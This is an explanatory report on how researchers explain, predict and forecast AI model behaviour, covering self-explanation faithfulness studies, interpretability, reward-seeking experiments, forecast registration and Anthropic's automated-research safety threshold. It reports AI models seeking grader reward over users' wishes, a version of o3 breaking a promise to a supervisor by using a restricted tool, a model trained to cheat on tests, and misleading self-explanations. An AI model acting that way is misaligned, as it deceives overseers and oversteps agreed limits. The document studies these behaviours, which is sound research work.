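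Some incidents are too rare to reproduce. The three that Anthropic disclosed in July came from six runs, which it found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one run in 23,500. To have a 95% chance of seeing one more such run by repeating the same mixture of tests, Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs, and each of the harmful runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The rate must be higher among runs that actually had internet access, but it could still be low.

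Investigators make a rare behaviour frequent enough to measure by starting close to the harmful moment or by making the situation more provocative. Both methods also change what they are measuring, because a model that continues an attack in a replay might never have started it, and a model that gives in to a determined tester might never face that pressure in ordinary use. A failure to reproduce an incident is weak evidence too. The response-selection fault that Anthropic couldn't reproduce on Sonnet 4 may have been absent from that model or may have needed conditions that the engineers didn't recreate.

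A successful fix can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. OpenAI eased much of the GPT-4o problem on the first night by changing the system prompt, yet nobody thinks the old prompt caused it. The new prompt reduced the symptom without changing the training. Similarly, isolating every test environment from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whether the models were reckless, confused or obedient.

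Sometimes a problem would have gone away without the repair. If a type of incident happens at random, twice a year on average, the chance of six months without one is 37% even if the repair does nothing. That chance falls to 5% only after 18 months, and by then the company will have replaced the model. Anthropic's newest models show less biased reasoning than Mythos 5, although the company wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained them. If the company had introduced a repair that year, people would have credited the repair with the improvement.

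Predicting what the repair should leave unchanged helps with this. Anthropic thinks that its exercises in accepting failure make a model less biased when it reads evidence, but it once worried that they made the model lazy. Either effect would reduce attacks in the simulated exercise. A lazy model should also give up on a hard task whose target is plainly in scope, whereas a less biased one should keep trying.

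## Testing explanations of a model's behaviour

Anthropic based its first explanation of the security incidents largely on what the models had written about their own situation, and its later experiments showed how unreliable those accounts were. People often rely on such accounts. A doctor who asks an AI model why it flagged a patient gets a fluent answer, but the answer may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Researchers can test explanations of ordinary behaviour on thousands of cases, because it is much easier to repeat than an incident.

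### Predicting the next answer

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. To test an explanation, a researcher shows the observer a question and the model's answer, then asks how the model will answer a related question. The observer predicts once without the explanation, as a baseline, and once with it. Suppose a model flags a patient for heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. If that is true, reading the explanation should help the observer predict the model's answer for a similar but much younger patient.

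Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement with *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The denominator is the room for improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has closed 9 points of a 30-point gap, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%. An NSG of 100% means the explanation made predictions perfect, and a negative NSG means it made them worse. The measure is unreliable when the observer already predicts well. A 2-point error in the measured gain changes the NSG by about 7 points if the baseline is 70%, but by 40 points if the baseline is 95%.

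Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five AI models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. The researchers turned seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or whether a car should swerve in a moral dilemma. They paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol, and used 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Using real cases avoided the medically inconsistent patients that artificial edits can produce. Because the paired questions were similar, the observers didn't need to know much else about the model's beliefs.

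The explanations raised observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is an NSG of 11% to 37%, so the best explanations eliminated about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average NSG varied by dataset, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations did not measurably help.

Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the resulting limit on prediction for Qwen3-32B, an open model. An observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations, so the explanations left out a lot that was predictable.

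Between 5% and 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

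The smallest models gave misleading explanations most often, at rates of 13% to 15%, while most of the others had rates of 6% to 9%. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words. Hidden prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual cause, because when models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but not if it changed their sex, race or age. The questions gave the models no clear reason to deceive anyone, so the results don't show how reliable the explanations would be if a model did have a reason to deceive.

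An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers even if it contains no information about how the model works. Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help to predict a sensible model's next answer. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the strongest three models from each family.

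| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models don't write any and had an advantage too. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

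But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could have supplied most of the useful information in a self-explanation after seeing only the question and the answer. An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour well is therefore only weak evidence that the model has described its own reasoning.

### People gain more confidence than accuracy

The observers in that study were AI models, and people may learn less from the same kind of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They saw one question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car.

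The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, an NSG of about 5%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If more than about 60 predictions changed between right and wrong, a net gain of 15 could easily be chance. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They saw the explanations in the second phase of the study, so practice may have contributed to both changes.

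The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, but misled volunteers when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

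Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two AI judges, whose accuracy rose by 15 to 32 points on average. They compared one of these judges with the human volunteers on questions both had answered. Its predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. A large gain for an AI judge is therefore poor evidence that a doctor or a safety inspector would learn as much.

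The difference between the two studies isn't all due to the observers, because Mayne and colleagues also used newer models and different questions. Still, to find out whether explanations help people, researchers should test them on people and measure accuracy rather than ask whether the explanations were helpful.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model instead of relying on its own account, in a field called *interpretability*. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* to predict how models would treat inputs unlike any in their training data.

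Researchers trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every acceptable string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())". Every unacceptable string met neither condition. A model could therefore get every training answer right by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree about strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, and the training data contained no such strings.

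After training, all the models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they applied different rules to new strings. Some counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a few used only the first bracket. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its *attention heads*, the components that control which parts of the input it draws on. In some models, at least one head reliably distinguished places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other places. That distinction helps with checking nesting but not with counting.

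Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads, and none learned the rule. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. These were out-of-sample tests, since the researchers could identify the heads using familiar inputs alone. But the models were tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which rules to look for.

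Large models are much harder to explain this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team had moved away from its original goal of breaking models down into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. A complete account had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

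Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. The company already uses such tools to monitor its models, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools may become more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads only the written reasoning will therefore miss more of what the model is doing.

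The translations are also explanations, and they can sound convincing without being right. Researchers could test them for simulatability by asking observers to predict a model's next action with and without the translation. As a placebo, they could give some observers a translation from a different run of the same task. If that helped just as much, the translations would be describing the task rather than the model's activity on the run being predicted.

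### Explaining behaviour by belief and motive

People often explain a model's behaviour by what it believed or wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs, but researchers can test whether assuming they do helps to predict their behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked the models 16 questions about each case. Some questions had to be answered with a probability and others with a decision, such as whether to test a patient.

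Smolin and Wilder used some of the model's answers to estimate a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For example, a model that acts as though a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease should order a test when told to test anyone above 33%, but not when the threshold is 50%. It should also respond the same way to an equivalent question about betting odds.

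For the most capable models, this one number was enough to put other answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. It also predicted answers in subject areas and to kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their formula. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. An explanation such as "the model believed the patient was probably ill" can therefore be predictive of a capable model's decision, at least for choices that depend on one uncertain fact.

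Motives are harder to test because different motives often lead to the same behaviour. Safety researchers worry about *reward-seeking*, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers, for instance during training. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to help them.

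Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, academic papers and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they define the result as:

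grader gap = *r*₁ − *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is how often the model uses the style after learning that the grader prefers it and users don't, and *r*₂ is how often it uses the style after learning the reverse. If *r*₁ is much larger than *r*₂, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

Teaching the model that the grader and users have opposing preferences helps to rule out two other explanations for its use of the style. If the model learned only that the grader likes the style, it might use the style because it assumed that users liked it too, or because the documents had brought the style to mind. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

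They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. This time the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
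|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than any single rate because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, which lowered both rates for the early version.

Reward-seeking is a better explanation than improved learning from the documents, although the comparison covers coding style rather than honesty. If the later version had simply been better at absorbing the documents, it should also have become more responsive to those that set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. In the coding-style tests, the gaps between these other authorities stayed fairly flat during training, while the grader's gap tended to grow.

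Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each version's motive. They then tested a version of the same open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

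Even a large gap doesn't identify the motive exactly. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to stop its developers from changing some other goal. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the view that the late version of o3 was just a reward-seeker, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. To tell some of these motives apart, researchers could teach a model that the grader no longer influences its training. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal should then lose interest in the grader.

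### Forecasting when a motive will appear

Explaining a model's behaviour by a motive is more useful if the explanation also predicts which kinds of training will produce that motive. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) derive such a prediction from a mathematical account of reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many training environments, such as seeking reward.

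A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the same 10,000 attempts cover 1,000 kinds of task, such a trick gets only ten chances, while a strategy that works on every kind of task still gets 10,000.

The post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare before training, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary for this is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. So each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety required for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

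Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested a related idea on real language models. They showed that the Price equation from evolutionary biology can describe how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning, even if nobody is rewarding that trait. In its simplest form, the equation is:

change in the trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

For each answer, *z* is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w* shows how strongly training favours the answer, and *w̄* is the average weight. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have higher weights.

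Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader. Those answers earn the reward 60% of the time, and the others earn it 50%. If training favours answers in proportion to their reward, the average weight is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016. The equation predicts a rise of 0.016 ÷ 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, so roughly 23% of answers will mention the grader after one round. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely tracked how traits changed in their models. The equation doesn't explain why answers with a trait earn more reward, so accurate predictions can't show what motivates a model.

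Other researchers could test the forecast about varied training by training copies of one model with the same amount of compute but on different numbers of tasks, then measuring the grader gap in each copy. If the gap didn't grow with the number of tasks, that would count against the theory. They would need to measure the gap and not just performance, because doing what users intend also works on many tasks.

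### Predicting without explaining

A system can also predict a model's behaviour well without giving any reasons. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained *behaviour forecasters*, which take in a question, a model's written reasoning and its answer, and produce only numbers. One forecaster estimated how likely the model was to repeat its answer if run again, and another estimated how much the answer depended on each part of the question. The researchers got the correct values by running the model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part removed.

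They compared the forecasters with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which read the same reasoning and predicted the same things. The table gives rank correlations for one small model, Qwen3.5-2B. A correlation of 1 means the predictions were in exactly the right order, and 0 means they were no better than chance.

| Predictor | Effect of removing part of the question | Chance of repeating the answer |
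|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecasters predicted the model's behaviour much better, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but they don't explain that behaviour. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to make something a good explanation.

The comparison was somewhat unequal because the forecasters had trained on many examples of the model's behaviour and the two larger models had not. A fairer comparison would give those models examples too.

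Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this better for predicting repeated answers than for predicting the effect of removing part of the question. With a second model, they trained a forecaster on only the question and the answer, without the reasoning. Its correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 on the first task but only from 0.72 to 0.71 on the second, where the reasoning therefore added little.

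The forecasters also did worse on unfamiliar material. When Levy and colleagues trained them on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, the correlations for repeated answers were between 0.005 and 0.24. Most rose a lot after some extra training on the new questions. A good explanation has an advantage here because someone who knows that a model relies heavily on a patient's age can predict its behaviour at a hospital that is new to it, without first collecting examples there.

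Different explanations can also predict equally well. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained five types of model to predict them. All five had low error. Li used SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each input mattered to each model. In three of the models, the share of available credit a person was using mattered more than missed payments, but in the other two the order was reversed. An analyst who had only the data couldn't have told which order was right.

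Li also proves that an explanation simpler than the model it describes can look accurate and then fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the explanation's average error is within *ε* of the true model's, but in some group of cases its error is higher by at least *δ*. If cases from that group replace a fraction *λ* of the original mix, then:

extra error ≥ *λδ* − *ε*

For example, suppose an explanation's overall error is within 1 percentage point of the true model's, but is 40 points higher for people with no credit history. If a bank expands and such people replace a quarter of its usual applicants, the explanation's error will be at least 0.25 × 40 − 1 = 9 points higher than the true model's.

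Researchers can often choose between explanations that fit the same data by finding a case where the explanations predict different behaviour. For example, the string "))((" can show whether a model checks that brackets are nested correctly or only counts them. If researchers can't find such a case, or the explanations differ only about what happens inside the model, they have to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

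### What an intervention test adds

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted the nesting rule, then disrupted them by making every head in the model spread its attention evenly. If the heads helped the model check nesting, it should have become worse at rejecting badly nested strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended more to the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with these heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Where other heads attended depended on how the string ended. Models with these heads became better at applying the rule, so the heads had been making them apply it less reliably, even though they had predicted its use just as well.

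Someone who only wanted to predict how a model would treat new strings could have used either type of head. But an engineer who strengthened the second type to reinforce the nesting rule would probably have weakened the rule. Prediction is enough for deciding whether to trust a model's next answer, but changing the model's behaviour requires knowing what causes it.

Interventions can mislead too. On familiar strings, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested nothing else might have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. An intervention that seems to have no effect is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, especially if the researcher has tried only one kind of input.

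Interventions can also help show whether a model's explanation of its behaviour comes from the process that produces its answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They based the training examples on the model's original behaviour and used a penalty to limit changes to that behaviour, but it still changed a little, so some examples became out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. A model that had only memorised the examples would have described its old behaviour.

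Guo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one run of the model into another, at many points, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. The answers and explanations of the model trained with the penalty therefore seem to depend on much of the same internal activity. A simulatability test couldn't have shown this, because an explanation can predict a model's answers well even if a different model wrote it.

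The experiments on o3 were also interventions. They show that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, which nobody could have learned just by watching it behave well. They don't show which part of training made those beliefs so important. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat some of the training with one feature changed, such as the variety of tasks, and measure the grader gap again.

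## Registering forecasts and opening the evidence to outsiders

A developer that runs such an experiment and gets a disappointing result can usually keep it to itself. Failed forecasts disappear even more easily, because people tend to forget them. If 100 commentators answer ten yes-or-no questions about next year's AI models by tossing coins, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. That commentator will look like an expert unless someone kept the other 99 sets of answers. *Registration* means recording a forecast and its scoring rule, with a date, before anyone knows the outcome.

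State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, keeps such a record of its own predictions. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A reader who remembered only the hits would think much better of the forecasters. But readers can't judge the forecasters' skill from these counts alone, because a 48% success rate would be excellent for long shots and poor for near certainties.

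### What registration changed in psychology

Some psychology journals offer *registered reports*, for which they decide whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

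A rough calculation shows how odd the 96% is. Suppose psychologists' hypotheses are right half the time, and their studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. The share of studies with positive results should then be:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

That is close to the figure for registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were right, these studies would support only 80% of them. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need hypotheses that are nearly always right and studies that almost never miss a real effect.

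Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason for the gap of 52 percentage points is that registered reports are less affected by selective publication and false positives. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have preferred it for claims they doubted, so the gap probably overstates the effect of registration.

Like a researcher publishing an ordinary paper, an AI company that explains an incident decides what to publish after seeing the results. If it would not have published a failed test, readers should give little weight to a successful one.

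Researchers who register a forecast can still choose how to analyse the data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant link. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (0.89 times) to nearly three times the odds (2.93).

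For *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams processed the data the same way, and on each hypothesis an average of a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Researchers who bet on the results in advance expected many more positive findings than the teams reported, and even those who had worked on the data overestimated the number.

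Different analyses of the same AI data can also give different results. METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores, for example, gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A forecaster should register the analysis along with the forecast, or promise to report every reasonable version of the analysis.

### What an entry contains

The entry below is an invented example about OpenAI's pretraining loss. Its central forecasts were worked out earlier for AI-assisted research and a research backlog, and the probabilities are illustrative.

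| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Claim | AI-assisted research caused most of the fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 |
| Rival | Stored research caused most of it, and OpenAI will have used it up by the end of 2026 |
| Baseline forecast | The loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate |
| Quantity to measure | Fall in log-perplexity per six months, from GPT-6.2 to the best OpenAI model released by 31 August 2027 |
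| Probabilities under the claim | Below 0.04: 5%. From 0.04 to 0.065: 20%. Above 0.065: 75% |
| Probabilities under the rival | Below 0.04: 75%. From 0.04 to 0.065: 20%. Above 0.065: 5% |
| Probabilities under the baseline | The same as under the claim |
| Data source | OpenAI's published figures, on the same sample of code |
| Scoring | Logarithmic score, on 30 September 2027 |
| Scorer | A named person outside OpenAI who has backed neither explanation |
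| If the data never appear | Mark the entry as unresolved and keep it in the record |

A fall of 0.07 would favour the claim over its rival by 15 to 1, while a fall of 0.05 would favour neither. But because the claim and the baseline have the same probabilities, no result could show that AI was the cause. To test that, the author would have to add a forecast that differs between the claim and the baseline, such as how fast a research team progresses without AI tools.

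The rule about missing data exists because the organisation being studied often controls the measurement. A forecasting survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' persuasion risk rating to "high". OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories that April, so nobody could score the answers.

### What the records show so far

That survey is one of the better public records. Epoch AI compared the 421 participants' forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025. The starting values for the benchmarks include OpenAI's o3 results, which came out while the survey was open.

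| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
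| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated hacking skill and revenue, and overestimated software repair and public concern. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not generally sceptical about AI. An out-of-date starting value caused part of the revenue error. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, the threefold growth that some forecasters assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion.

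The forecasters did worse on OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the model autonomy rating, and 30% for the rating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

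The survey also shows why a good record of forecasts may not test the theories behind them. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave more aggressive forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

In spring 2026 a panel of experts erred on the low side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task that any model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was most of the increase that both groups had forecast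 by the end of the year.

The experts had in effect forecast a slowdown. METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling every 131 days, and if the 80% horizon kept the same pace, the record would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of December, which is higher than the experts' forecast. The survey stayed open until 11 May, three days after METR's result, so scoring the forecasts properly would require the date of each person's answer.

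The institute asks its panel some questions more than once, so it can also measure how much people have changed their minds without relying on their memories. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, about twice the change among experts.

Outsiders can also correct a record when they can see the exact questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance of it becoming the majority view. The institute revised its report and launch post after critics pointed this out.

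In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then surpasses people at everything. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project estimated that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Weighting each prediction equally gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The project therefore preferred to average by category, a choice it would not have had if the averaging rule had been fixed in advance.

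The scenario's forecast of time horizons is harder to score because the project published a graph that contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a trajectory from the underlying model. The project rightly reported both numbers, but the score for the published forecast is 0.66 because readers in 2025 saw the mistaken graph.

By November 2026, progress was instead faster than forecast. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz judged to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Greenblatt's forecast for the year had also been far too low. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software research must have sped up two- to threefold to double overall progress,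 because growth in training compute did not speed up too.

Experts have also overestimated how much AI helps. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. Economists had predicted the tools would cut working time by 39%, and machine learning experts 38%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. If nobody had collected forecasts beforehand, many people would probably have called the slowdown obvious.

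### A safety threshold that depends on the cause

At Anthropic, the explanation for faster progress affects the company's safety obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can reach it with models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It can also reach it through faster progress, if two conditions hold:

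- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff or computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

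Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more compute together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Two companies with identical graphs could therefore be on opposite sides of this threshold if one had automated its research and the other had hired more people. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has important redactions, so how Anthropic explains its progress affects how much outsiders can examine. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

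"Plausible" is a sensible standard for a safety rule, because by the time anyone proved the cause it might be too late to act. But Anthropic gives no probability or test for it, so two people who both put the chance that AI is responsible at 25% could disagree about whether the condition holds. Anthropic (2026) also reworded the definition in April after readers found it unclear, and the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August list another update to the threshold. Anyone who forecasts when a company will cross such a threshold should specify which version counts.

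Reasonable people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in November from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

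On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Allowing this makes sense because a faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. In a filing eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it didn't notice a past acceleration until after it happened.

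A decision based on expectation is a forecast, though, and this one lacks most of what an entry should contain. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

### What outsiders could not check

Much of the missing evidence was in METR's assessment, which Anthropic had the right to redact. METR could share its main conclusions about risk but could not publish most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help rival companies move faster. This is a serious reason, because many safety researchers fear faster progress everywhere.

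Much of the redacted material concerns why AI progress sped up. Cotra notes that it includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is now responsible for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz says it also includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop further acceleration, and Zinner says it includes forecasts of how future models will score. Readers can thus examine the evidence that progress sped up much better than the evidence about why. Full publication might not settle the cause, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that METR itself did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

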